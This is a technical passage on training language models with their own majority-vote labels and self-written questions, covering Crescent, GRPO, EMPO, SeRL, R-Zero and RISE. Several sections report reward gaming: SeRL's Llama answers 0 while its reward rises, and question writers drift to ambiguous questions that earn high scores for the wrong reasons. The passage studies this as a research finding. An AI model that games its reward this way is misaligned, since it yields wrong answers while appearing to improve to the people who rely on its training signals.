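Crescent's training therefore lacks much of what makes reinforcement learning difficult and distinctive. A robot's action changes the situation it faces next, and the robot has to work out which of many earlier actions led to a success. Crescent's training involves neither, and it doesn't estimate how promising a half-finished solution is. GRPO shares this limitation, since it also gives every word of a response the same advantage. The bandit structure is thus no reason against calling filtered fine-tuning a policy update, but it does limit which lessons from reinforcement learning in general apply.

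Training on a kept response reinforces its good and bad steps alike. Suppose a response to the problem about Tom's apples divides 20 by 3, gets 6.5 instead of 6.67, and rounds down to 6. The answer matches the label, so training makes the faulty division more likely along with the other steps. Over many samples, the effect of such errors tends to cancel out, because faulty steps appear more often in responses that miss the label. Crescent keeps one response per question and has no rejected ones to compare it with, so the errors have to cancel out across different questions.

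In early experiments, Singh and colleagues tried a technique from STaR that shows the model the correct answer to a difficult problem and asks for a solution that reaches it. This produced many more solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and a filter that checks only the final answer keeps all of them.

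## The majority vote as a reward

The derivations so far assumed a fixed label. In a self-training loop, the label is the majority vote among the model's own samples, so changing the parameters changes both the responses and the label used to score them. The policy gradient formula assumes that the reward doesn't depend on the parameters, but it still holds with enough votes, for a reason that also shows what the loop maximises.

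### The objective behind the vote

Let $P_\theta(a)$ be the probability that a response to a given question ends in answer $a$, added up over all the ways of reaching it. With unlimited votes, the winner is the answer with the largest $P_\theta(a)$, which statisticians call the mode. A response earns the consensus reward if it ends in the mode, so the expected reward is

$$J(\theta)=\max_a P_\theta(a).$$

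If the mode $\hat a$ has any lead, a small enough change in $\theta$ can't change which answer leads. The label is therefore constant near the current parameters, and the gradient of $J$ is $\nabla_\theta P_\theta(\hat a)$. An outside teacher who supplied $\hat a$ as the label would produce the same gradient. The argument fails only at an exact tie, where the maximum is not differentiable.

Real loops use a limited number of votes. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) draw 32 responses to each question, find the most common answer and score all 32 against it. The expected reward is then the winning answer's average share of the votes. Holding the label fixed still gives the exact gradient of this expected reward, apart from a correction for tied votes.

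Either way, the objective is the model's confidence in its most probable answer (the mode), and it does not depend on the correct answer, $a^*$. With a gold reward, the objective would be $P_\theta(a^*)$. The two objectives coincide on questions where the mode is correct. When the mode is wrong, raising its probability usually lowers $P_\theta(a^*)$. Shafayat and colleagues write that the objective encourages consistency "independently of correctness", and point out that a model could earn the maximum reward by giving an identical response to every prompt. A model that always answered correctly would earn the same reward. Whether training moves towards the first outcome or the second depends on where it starts, and over many rounds it can end in collapse.

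### Five votes, one kept response

Crescent takes five votes and trains on one response from the winning side. Let $w_a$ be the probability that answer $a$ wins a vote among $m$ samples. When $a$ wins, the average update is $\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(a)$, by the fixed-label argument. Averaging over all possible votes gives the expected first-step gradient:

$$g=\sum_a w_a\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(a).$$

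With a single vote, $w_a$ equals $P_\theta(a)$, each term becomes $\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a)$, and the sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. A model that trains on its own unselected samples has, on average, no direction to move in. All the signal comes from selection. (Crescent without its vote still lowered Llama3's accuracy, which suggests that the noise in such training does harm of its own.) Subtracting the zero sum gives a more useful form:

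$$g=\sum_a \big(w_a-P_\theta(a)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(a).$$

The update favours an answer if it wins votes more often than it turns up in single samples.

Suppose a model gives only two answers to a question, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The more common answer wins a vote among five samples if it appears three, four or five times, so it wins with probability $0.346+0.259+0.078=0.683$, whether it is right or wrong. If the less common answer is right, a single sample is right 40 per cent of the time, but Crescent's label is right only 31.7 per cent of the time. With 64 samples, the number TTRL uses, the more common answer would win about 95 per cent of the time.

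When there are two possible answers, the whole gradient is a multiple of $\nabla_\theta P$, where $P$ is the probability of the more common answer. The table gives the multiple.

| Average push towards the more common answer | P = 0.55 | P = 0.6 | P = 0.8 | P = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three votes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Five votes | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 1.03 |
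| Unlimited votes | 1.82 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.05 |

The last row shows the $1/p$ weighting that follows from a fixed label, which gives the most closely contested questions the largest weight. Labelling by five votes almost reverses that pattern. Each label on a closely contested question still has a large effect, but another five votes would often have produced the opposite label, and the two effects mostly cancel on average. Crescent draws only one set of five votes per question, so it gets mainly noise from such questions.

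### When the most common answer is right

The Marquis de Condorcet proved the first jury theorem in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* explains, the theorem concerns a majority vote between two options. It assumes that the voters are independent and competent, meaning that each is right with a probability above one half. The majority is then more likely to be right as the jury grows, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent. If each voter is right less than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches zero instead.

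When a question has many possible answers, the requirement is weaker, because the correct answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30 per cent of the time but makes diverse errors. The correct answer wins a five-way vote about 54 per cent of the time if no two wrong answers ever match, counting its share of random tie-breaks, but only 16 per cent of the time if all the wrong answers are the same. Sun and colleagues justify Crescent's vote by arguing that many routes lead to the one correct answer, which in effect assumes that errors are scattered.

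Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways a label can be wrong. The model's most probable answer (the mode) may be wrong, or the sampled vote may not select it. They prove that for two answers the probability of the second failure is at most $e^{-2m(p-1/2)^2}$, where $m$ is the number of votes and $p$ is the probability of a correct response, so it shrinks exponentially as votes are added. If the mode is wrong, more votes only make the wrong label more certain. For this reason, *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls voting a "mode amplifier". Without outside information, the model generally can't distinguish a confident wrong majority from a confident right one.

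Condorcet's independence assumption holds for any one question, because the samples are independent draws given the model and the question, so the arithmetic above is sound in that case. But all the draws share the same gaps in knowledge and the same tendency to misread the question, so across a set of questions the errors concentrate on particular ones. If a model has a 60 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, a large enough vote gets nearly all of them right, but if it always answers the same 60 per cent of the questions correctly and always fails the rest, voting adds nothing. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), writing about democracy, regard voter independence as "notoriously violated". They replace Condorcet's conclusion with a more modest one, that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups.

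Even that can be too optimistic about language models on hard questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers from each of two small models to each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama-3-8B, because a few large gains, of up to 70 points, outweighed many losses. But it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6 per cent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 per cent for Llama. In the formula for $g$, a loss means that $w_a$ is below $P_\theta(a)$ for the correct answer, so on most of these questions the consensus reward would train the model away from the correct answer. Even in the group of questions where a model's answers agreed most, the majority was right 52.5 per cent of the time for Qwen and 28.6 per cent for Llama, when guessing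 among four options gives 25 per cent.

Voting can help much more on grade-school mathematics. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* cites a result for Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, where single answers scored 56.5 per cent and a vote over 40 samples scored 74.4. Voting helped Llama3, Crescent's starting model, much less, adding about three points without worked examples and nothing with them. The accuracy gained by voting is also the average of $w_a-P_\theta(a)$ for correct answers, so these figures indicate how strongly the vote pushes the model towards the truth. They are only a rough guide, because Crescent trains on its own questions, which may be easier or harder than GSM8K's, but the weak push for Llama3 is another sign that much of its zero-shot gain came from elsewhere. Training on one question also changes the answers to others, and wrong labels on different questions may partly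 cancel.

Several methods try to make the voters less alike. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) describes two of them. Co-Reward also compares each response with the majority answer to a paraphrase of the question, and RLCCF pools votes from several models. Paraphrasing can help if an error depends on the wording, but not if the model lacks the necessary knowledge. A second model helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes, though its votes are then information from outside the model being trained.

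Another option is to weight the votes by confidence. *CoRE* (2026) generalises majority voting so that a smaller group of responses can win if their reasoning is more alike and the model gave their words higher probability. This works only if confidence separates right from wrong among answers to the same question. Bahuguna tested a related signal on Qwen, the gap in log-probability between the chosen option letter and the next best. Across the whole benchmark, correct answers had a large gap about 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. This difference disappeared among answers to the same question, which are the ones a vote compares. Qwen's minority answers also had a median gap of at least 20 natural-log units, which indicates very high confidence. These results don't refute *CoRE*, because it averages confidence over a whole response instead of measuring it at the answer, but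 they make its central assumption less safe.

### In what sense the reward is sparse

Reinforcement learning researchers call a reward *sparse* when the learner seldom receives any, either because it arrives only at the end of a long sequence of actions or because it is zero on nearly every attempt. A gold reward for a hard problem is sparse in both ways. The consensus reward is sparse only in the first way, since it arrives once per response, after hundreds of words, and does not score the individual steps.

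At least one response to each question earns the majority-vote reward, because the winning answer has at least one vote. The only exceptions are questions on which no response contains a readable answer, and Shafayat and colleagues drop these. A gold reward may go to no response at all. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, 53 per cent of groups of 64 responses contain no correct one, as do 95 per cent of groups of five. The model learns nothing from those groups under a gold reward, but under a majority-vote reward it learns to repeat its most common mistake. The majority vote therefore provides a training signal more often without making it more informative, and on the hardest questions no signal would be better.

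Crescent also keeps the questions whose five answers all differ, each with a randomly picked label. If the model were equally likely to give any of the possible answers to such a question, $w_a$ would equal $P_\theta(a)$ for each of them and the expected gradient would be zero, so these questions would add noise but no bias. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), Huang and colleagues kept a self-written question only if the model answered it with high confidence. If Crescent required four matching votes out of five, 42 per cent of draws in the two-answer example would pass, and the more common answer would supply 79 per cent of the labels instead of 68. Like a larger vote, the threshold reduces noise but strengthens the most common answer whether or not it is correct.

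Wang and colleagues keep the questions with split votes but make smaller updates on them. Their method matched or beat the strongest competing vote-based method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. It addresses only unreliable votes, because Wang and colleagues consider it impossible to tell from the model's own answers when the most common one is wrong.

Unlike Crescent, GRPO gets no signal from a group whose answers all agree, which happens less often in larger groups. If the model gives an answer with probability 0.95, five samples all agree on it 77 per cent of the time, but 64 samples do so only 4 per cent of the time. If five responses give five different answers, the response that wins the tie-break gets an advantage of 2 and the others get −0.5 each. GRPO then strongly reinforces a response chosen at random, as Crescent does.

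### Rewarding partial agreement

A majority vote gives no reward to a close runner-up. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2025) proposes a softer reward, Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO). It groups the sampled responses by the meaning of their final answers and rewards each response with its group's share of the samples. If five responses to the question about Tom's apples give the answers 6, 6, 5, 5 and 7, each response with a 6 or a 5 gets 0.4 and the one with a 7 gets 0.2. A majority vote would have to pick 6 or 5 at random and give the other no reward.

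As the name indicates, EMPO aims to reduce entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's answers are. With unlimited samples its reward is $P_\theta(a)$, and the policy gradient is

$$\sum_a P_\theta(a)\,\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a)=\tfrac12\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a P_\theta(a)^2 .$$

The sum on the right is the probability that two independent samples agree. EMPO therefore maximises this probability, which is closely related to reducing entropy, though reducing entropy itself would require a reward of $\log P_\theta(a)$. Treating the reward as a constant when differentiating halves the gradient here but doesn't change its direction. The left-hand side is also exactly the expected first-step gradient of a loop like Crescent that takes three votes, breaks ties at random and keeps one response, so a small vote averaged over many draws acts as a soft reward.

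In practice the two rewards are even closer, because EMPO uses GRPO's normalisation. When the rewards in a group take only two values, normalisation gives the same result whether those values are 1 and 0 or 0.6 and 0.2. EMPO and a majority vote therefore produce identical advantages for the answers 6, 6, 6, 5 and 7. The advantages differ only when the vote is tied or when the losing answers have unequal support.

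EMPO also filters out questions with very high entropy, because their answers are unreliable, and those with very low entropy, because more training on them risks overconfidence.

Zhang and colleagues used EMPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 20,000 mathematics questions without using the answers. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 30.7 to 48.1 per cent, compared with 46.8 for GRPO with gold answers. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, EMPO training on free-form questions raised the general Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1 to 50.1 per cent, while GRPO with gold answers reached 54.5. As with Crescent, a better prompt could achieve part of the improvement, since the untrained model scored 46.8 when given five worked examples. The 3-billion-parameter version scored slightly higher with five examples and no training (35.3) than after EMPO (34.1). The 14-billion-parameter version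 gives stronger evidence of a real improvement, as it scored 51.4 with the examples and 58.8 after EMPO.

Simple text rules can decide whether two mathematical answers match, but for the free-form questions EMPO uses a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. He et al. list the need to extract and compare answers as a general limit on agreement rewards.

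Majority voting is even harder to apply to translation and summarisation, because good translations of a paragraph almost never match and may not even fall into clear groups. *Semantic Voting* replaces matching with similarity. It samples 64 responses, turns each into a vector with a small embedding model, and keeps only the largest cluster to remove stray outputs. It then scores each remaining response by its average cosine similarity to the others. If similarity were 1 for equivalent answers and 0 for all others, this score would be essentially EMPO's reward. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a kind of supervised training that makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other.

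The experiments covered six Llama and Qwen models translating into English from four languages. Scores on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose in all 24 combinations of model and language. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and German, BLEU rose from 16.4 to 20.2, while a method that rewards the model's own confidence cut it to 7.3. The confidence method did better in some other cases, including all four languages for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses made the models worse than before training in nearly all cases, so the gains depend on which response is preferred and don't come merely from further training on the model's own text.

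A response scores higher when it is more typical, so a mistranslation that most samples share still raises its score. The reward also depends on the embedding model. For the smallest Llama model, average BLEU rose from 3.6 to 5.1 with one embedding model but was 3.5 with another. When the experimenters used similarity directly as a reward in GRPO, average performance was competitive with EMPO's but varied more from run to run. They attribute the variation to the fine ranking that similarity produces, in which many of the small differences between responses are wrong. EMPO makes fewer such distinctions because it gives all responses in a cluster the same reward.

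## Self-written questions and the diversity filter as the environment

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the situations in which a program acts. When a model trains on GSM8K, for example, the dataset supplies the problems. The derivations so far also took the question as given and showed how training changes the answers. In a self-training loop, the model also writes the questions, so they depend on the same parameters that training changes.

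### The term that answer training leaves out

Let $q_\theta(x)$ be the probability that the model writes question $x$ when it receives the bait prompt. Let $V_\theta(x)=\max_a P_\theta(a\mid x)$ be the expected consensus reward for that question with unlimited votes. The full objective averages over questions as well as responses:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\sum_x q_\theta(x)\,V_\theta(x).$$

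Both factors depend on $\theta$, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta V_\theta(x)\big]}_{\text{answering}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_\theta}\big[V_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(x)\big]}_{\text{question writing}}.$$

Filtered fine-tuning and GRPO follow the answering term, except in how they weight each question. The question-writing term is also a policy gradient, where the action is the question and the reward is how much the model's answers to it agree. Crescent omits this term because it trains the model to make answers more probable given their questions, but doesn't train it to make the questions more or less probable.

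Including the term would do harm. With the average agreement $\bar V$ as a baseline, it becomes $\mathbb{E}[(V_\theta(x)-\bar V)\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(x)]$, which raises the probability of questions on which the model's answers agree more than average. Suppose half of a model's questions are simple sums with agreement of 0.95 and half are longer problems with agreement of 0.55, so the objective is 0.75. If the model writes simple sums nine times out of ten, the objective rises to 0.91 although no answer has changed. It would be higher still if the model only ever asked for 1 + 1. Gold rewards would not fix this, because accuracy is also highest on easy questions.

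Training on the words of the questions as well as the answers wouldn't restore the missing term. If every question counts equally, the expected gradient from the questions is $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(x)]$, which is zero for the same reason that the expected update is zero in a loop with a single vote.

The omission hardly matters for Crescent, because it draws all its questions before training starts and they stay fixed from then on. It matters when the loop repeats, because the model may have become better at answering while still writing questions of the old difficulty, and its answers to most of those will then be nearly unanimous. Rewarding the question writer for disagreement goes too far the other way, because $1-V_\theta(x)$ is largest for questions on which no two answers match, and some of those are nonsense. Later systems therefore aim for questions with an intermediate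 level of agreement.

### Why the middle of the range

For a fixed label, each response matches with probability $p$, and the variance of the 0/1 reward is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 at $p=0.5$, 0.09 at $p=0.9$ and zero at $p=1$. The policy gradient for one question is the covariance between the reward and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\|\nabla_\theta p\|^2\;\le\;p(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\|^2 .$$

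A question with little reward variance can't produce a large gradient, however many responses the loop samples. But the model may still learn little from a question with high variance.

The argument is weaker for GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor $p(1-p)$. But GRPO still learns nothing from groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong. With eight responses per question, these make up 43 per cent of groups at $p=0.9$ and less than 1 per cent at $p=0.5$.

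The variance also doesn't indicate whether the label is right. If a model gives two answers to a question equally often, the reward variance is at its maximum, and chance decides which answer becomes the majority label.

### Filtering the questions in SeRL

The simplest way to control difficulty is to leave the question writer untrained and discard unsuitable questions. *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from 500 human-written problems in the MATH training set. At every training step, the model is given eight example questions, two from this seed set and six from its own earlier output, and writes new ones. The examples allow the questions to change with the model's ability even though the model isn't trained to write them.

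A filter then removes four kinds of question:

- those that overlap too much with an existing question (a score above 0.7 on ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order)
- those that mention images, graphs, files or other things the model can't handle
- those shorter than 3 words or longer than 150
- those whose majority answer gets less than 20 or more than 80 per cent of 16 votes.

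The model trains on the remaining questions by reinforcement learning with the consensus reward.

Over three rounds of 7,500 self-written questions, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 47.6 to 52.6 per cent on MATH-500, a test set of 500 competition problems, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 74.2 to 75.8. Reinforcement learning with gold answers to 7,500 human-written problems reached 49.7 and 74.8, but it ran for only one round. Fang and colleagues also report a comparison in which only the source of the questions differs. After one round with the consensus reward, Llama scored 49.8 with the human-written problems and 48.6 with its own, and Qwen scored 75.4 and 74.2. Each model thus scored 1.2 points lower with its own questions, a difference of six test problems. The human-written problems had an advantage because they came from the same collection as the test.

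Without the limits on agreement, Llama's MATH-500 score fell to 11.6 per cent while its average reward kept rising. The model had started ending its responses with the answer 0, even when its working had reached a different answer, such as $(3,\pi/2)$. Fang and colleagues attribute this to questions that were too hard to produce a reliable majority answer.

The upper limit probably mattered as well. They argue that the model learns nothing from a unanimous question because the advantage is zero, which is true of GRPO. But their main algorithm, Reinforce++, subtracts the average reward over a whole batch of questions instead of over one question's responses. If all 16 responses to a question give the answer 0, they all get a positive advantage whenever responses to other questions in the batch agree less, and the update pushes the model further towards 0. The upper limit of 80 per cent removes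 such questions before they can have this effect.

### Training the question writer in R-Zero

A filter can only select from the questions the model writes. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) train the question writer as well. They make two copies of one base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. They then train the copies in turn with GRPO, keeping one frozen while the other trains.

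The Solver answers each new question ten times, and $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match the majority. The Challenger's reward for the question is

$$\max\!\Big(0,\;1-2\,\big|\hat p-\tfrac12\big|-\frac{|C|}{B}\Big),$$

where $B$ is the number of questions in the batch and $|C|$ is the number in the same cluster. Questions fall into one cluster if their wording overlaps strongly on BLEU. Huang, Yu and colleagues call $\hat p$ the Solver's "empirical accuracy", although it measures only agreement.

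| Share of answers that agree | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question reward in the full objective (agreement) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Variance of the answer reward | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0 |
| R-Zero's reward before the repetition penalty | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

After its update, the Challenger writes 8,000 candidate questions. The Solver answers each question ten times and trains only on those where three to seven of the answers agree, using the majority answer as the label.

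Using two copies separates the two terms of the gradient. Each copy has its own parameters and its own reward, so the pair no longer optimizes a single objective. The Challenger's reward also depends on the Solver and falls when the Solver improves. *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026) reports this pattern in a similar pair trained to use search tools. The question writer's reward rose at first, then declined to a stable positive level as questions that had been informative became easy. In ordinary reinforcement learning a falling reward is a bad sign, but here it can mean that the Solver is learning.

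The project page for *R-Zero* gives the results by round, averaged over mathematics benchmarks:

| Average mathematics score (per cent) | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| Solver trained on an untrained Challenger's questions | 44.4 | 51.9 |
| R-Zero, one round | 48.1 | 53.4 |
| R-Zero, three rounds | 49.1 | 54.7 |

Training the Challenger added 3.7 points for the smaller model in the first round and 1.5 for the larger one. For the larger model, questions from an untrained Challenger produced about half of the gain. This is encouraging for simple loops like Crescent, at least with capable models.

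*Self-Questioning Language Models* (SQLM) describes a similar pair. Its only input is a prompt naming a topic, much like Crescent's bait prompt. The question writer earns a reward if the problem is neither too easy nor too difficult, which SQLM judges by counting how many of the solver's answers match the majority. The solver earns the consensus reward. The method improved models at three-digit multiplication, algebra and programming. For programming, the question writer can produce unit tests, so running the code replaces the vote. *Absolute Zero* (2025), in which one model both proposes and solves coding tasks, similarly checks answers by running code.

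Search can also move the questions towards the middle. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) modifies existing questions, scores the results with R-Zero's formula for agreement and selects the pools that score well. This makes up for the missing question-writing term without training the question writer or computing a gradient for that term.

### Questions that only look hard

When half of a model's answers to a question agree, the question may be at the edge of what the model can do, or it may have no single answer. Suppose a model writes, "Tom has 20 dollars and buys as many apples as he can at 3 dollars each. How many does he have?" Some responses will give 6, the number of apples, and others will give 2, the number of dollars left. If the split is even, the question gets R-Zero's maximum reward before the repetition penalty.

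As repeated training improves the solver, agreement on well-posed questions rises and they lose their reward. Improvement gives no reason to expect more agreement on ambiguous questions, so they keep their reward. A reward for medium agreement should therefore favour ill-posed questions more and more, unless something else removes them.

Huang, Yu and colleagues note that very low agreement often indicates an ambiguous or ill-posed question, and they use the limits of three and seven matching answers to remove such questions. When they dropped those limits, the 4-billion-parameter model's average fell by 1.7 points in mathematics and by 4.5 on general reasoning. But the limits can't remove a question with two equally popular readings, because its level of agreement is in the middle of the permitted range. VentureBeat reports that 79 per cent of R-Zero's majority labels were correct in the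 first round and that the share fell as the questions got harder. Part of that decline would happen even if every question were well-posed, since a solver makes more mistakes on harder problems.

The clearest evidence comes from *RISE* (Xu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which trains a vision-language model to write and answer questions about some 47,000 unlabelled pictures. Its difficulty score is $\min(c,1-c)$, where $c$ is the share of answers that agree. This is exactly half of R-Zero's reward before the penalty. When training relied on this score without checks on the questions, the proportion of questions that were valid and correctly labelled fell steadily to below 10 per cent. Many were about a size or quantity that a single picture can't show. The model can only guess the answers to such questions, and its guesses vary in a way that earns a high score.

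The remedy is a supervisor, which is the current solver with a different prompt. It checks whether a question makes sense and can be answered from the picture alone, and later whether the majority answer is correct. A valid question adds 0.2 to the question writer's reward. This bonus is too small to rule out bad questions on its own, because an invalid question with evenly split answers still earns 0.5, while a valid one with 90 per cent agreement earns 0.3. The selection of the solver's training data is stricter, because a question must pass both checks to be included.

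| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, average over seven benchmarks (48.17 before training) | 20 steps | 40 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor, roles switch every 20 steps | 49.58 | 50.32 | 49.96 |
| No supervisor, roles switch every 5 steps | 50.43 | 50.42 | 44.85 |
| Supervisor, roles switch every 20 steps | 49.81 | 50.80 | 50.80 |
| Supervisor, roles switch every 5 steps | 50.64 | 51.65 | 51.71 |
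| Full RISE, with a bonus for neglected skills | 51.20 | 51.74 | 52.26 |

Without a supervisor, faster switching gave a better model after 20 steps and a much worse one after 60. Fresher feedback helps the question writer keep up with the solver, but also helps it find questions that score well for the wrong reasons. So fresh samples, which helped in experiments with gold rewards, don't necessarily help when the question writer can exploit the reward.

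A model can screen its own questions because judging whether a question is answerable is a different task from answering it. Xu, Miao and colleagues checked the judgements against a separate model, Qwen3.5-Plus. For most of the training, the supervisor caught around 90 per cent of the bad samples, and about 70 per cent of the samples it rejected were bad. If half of all samples were bad, these rates would leave about 31 good samples and 5 bad ones out of every 100. The supervisor rejects many usable questions, but the model can write more.

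*Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps R-Zero's reward for medium agreement and its repetition penalty, while *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge as a third role beside the Challenger and the Solver. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards questions on which several variants of the Solver disagree. This is less likely to help with ambiguity, because a question with two readings can divide the variants as easily as it divides one model's samples.

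### What the diversity filter changes

Crescent's diversity filter changes how often each kind of question appears in training. It compares questions before the model has answered any of them. The filter is easy to mistake for exploration, the part of reinforcement learning in which a program tries actions it would otherwise seldom choose, to see what reward they bring. But it doesn't score responses or make the model try a wider range of responses to a given question.

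The filter can still matter a great deal. If 7,500 of Crescent's 75,000 candidates were paraphrases of the problem about Tom's apples, a tenth of an unfiltered training set would in effect be one question. If the model tended to get that problem wrong, thousands of labels would contain the same mistake. In the notation above, the filter replaces $q_\theta$ in the answering term with another distribution $q'$ and leaves the reward for each response unchanged.

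The form of $q'$ depends on what happens to the near-duplicates. In strict rejection sampling, the loop would delete them and draw again. Let $A(x)$ be 1 if question $x$ is far enough from the questions already kept and 0 otherwise. The next question to be kept then has the distribution

$$q'(x)\propto q_\theta(x)\,A(x),$$

so the acceptable questions keep their relative probabilities. SeRL's filter on overlapping questions works like this. Crescent instead asks the model to modify the near-duplicate, which gives

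$$q'(x)=q_\theta(x)\,A(x)+\sum_{x'}q_\theta(x')\,\big(1-A(x')\big)\,m_\theta(x\mid x'),$$

where $m_\theta(x\mid x')$ is the probability that the model turns $x'$ into $x$. The sum can include questions that the bait prompt would almost never produce. Crescent's filter is therefore partly a second way of writing questions, and removing it, which lowered Llama3's accuracy, removes those questions along with the variety. The rewriting prompt might also account for the greater difficulty that Sun and colleagues observed in diversified questions, since a distance threshold alone has no obvious reason to favour hard ones.

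R-Zero's repetition penalty acts earlier. It is part of the Challenger's reward, so it changes $q_\theta$ and therefore what the Challenger writes next. The penalty is mild. If a quarter of a batch is paraphrases of one evenly split question, each paraphrase still gets a reward of 0.75, while an original question with 70 per cent agreement gets less than 0.6. Even so, removing the penalty lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average from 49.1 to 45.8. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* multiplies its similar penalty by ten, so a group of paraphrases that makes up a tenth of the pool gets no reward.

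SeRL's ablations don't show that variety matters more than other properties of the questions. When Fang and colleagues removed the overlap filter, Llama's MATH-500 score dropped from 52.6 to 48.8. It dropped to 48.0 without the keyword filter and to 47.6, its score before training, without the length filter. The keyword and length filters mostly remove defective questions, such as ones that refer to a missing picture. Each of the three simple filters seems to account for most of the gain, which suggests that the differences are partly noise or that the method fails easily when any kind of bad question gets through.

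A student project at Stanford, *CS224R Final Report* (2025), comes closer to isolating the harm that narrow questions do. Its question writer only chooses difficulty settings. A rule-based generator then produces a solvable problem with those settings, and a program checks the answers, so ill-posed questions and wrong majority labels can't cause a failure. The question writer's reward was $p(1-p)$, the variance itself, which is highest for problems of medium difficulty. The solver still did worse than one trained on a fixed dataset, and it deteriorated during training. The report attributes this to collapse of the question writer, and examines diversity regularisation and mixing in curated problems as remedies.

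All the similarity measures in these systems compare the text of problems, which doesn't always show whether the problems require similar skills. Cutting a 20-metre rope into 3-metre pieces requires the same division as Tom's apples, but the two problems share few words and have different topics, so a filter would probably keep both. Asking how many dollars Tom has left instead of how many apples he can buy changes only the last few words and adds a step of arithmetic, yet a filter might treat the second problem as a near-duplicate. Crescent's embedding network captures more of a sentence's meaning than BLEU or ROUGE-L, but it too measures mainly wording and topic.

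RISE tries to measure skill more directly. The question writer must assign each question to one of six categories, such as fine-grained perception, logical reasoning, or mathematics and counting, and the supervisor checks the assignment. A category that has been rare recently earns a bonus of up to 0.2. Without this bonus, the questions clustered in a few categories, notably counting and estimation, because those most easily produced split answers. Adding the bonus raised the average after 60 steps by about half a point. Six categories describe skill only coarsely, and two questions about counting may still be almost the same.

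### Variety among responses

Exploration in the usual sense requires variety among the responses to one question. Some methods reward variety in responses, but their definitions of variety differ.

*Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) defines an "intrinsic diversity" score for a single response. The score measures how widely the model's token activations in a middle layer spread in different directions, with more weight on tokens that receive more attention. If a response repeats the same reasoning, its activations are similar and the score is low. For each question, the method drops correct solutions that score more than half a standard deviation below the average. It uses gold answers to identify the correct solutions, so it isn't a consensus method.

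For Qwen2.5-1.5B, this filter raised accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, from 41.6 to 42.7 per cent and shortened the average response from 1,424 tokens to 1,260. Adding the score as a reward in GRPO raised average accuracy over three Qwen models and two tasks from 69.2 to 70.7 per cent and cut the average length from 974 tokens to 710. The score therefore helps reduce repetitive reasoning. It does little for exploration, because a model could give the same internally varied response to a question every time and still score well. Zhong and colleagues' main results are for single answers generated with the randomness turned off, so they don't show whether pass@k rose or fell.

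Another part of their method is more closely related to exploration. When an attempt at a difficult question fails, they look for a point where the reasoning had already reached the gold answer, cut the response there and ask for a final answer. This recovers correct solutions that would otherwise be lost, which gives difficult questions a larger share of the training data. On its own, it raised the MedQA score from 41.6 to 44.5, more than the diversity filter did. A self-training loop can't use this technique directly because it has no gold answer to look for.

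*Evolving Language Models without Labels* introduces EVOL-RL, which keeps the majority answer as the main signal and adds a bonus for reasoning that differs from the other responses to the same question. Its developers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 AIME problems without their answers and tested it on the 2025 problems. Training on the majority reward alone gave a pass@1 of 4.6 per cent and a pass@16 of 18.5 per cent, while adding the bonus raised these to 16.4 and 37.9 per cent. The bonus therefore preserved far more of the model's range and also improved its single answers. But the majority still determines which answer counts as correct, so the bonus can keep alternative lines of reasoning in use but provides no evidence that a minority answer is right.

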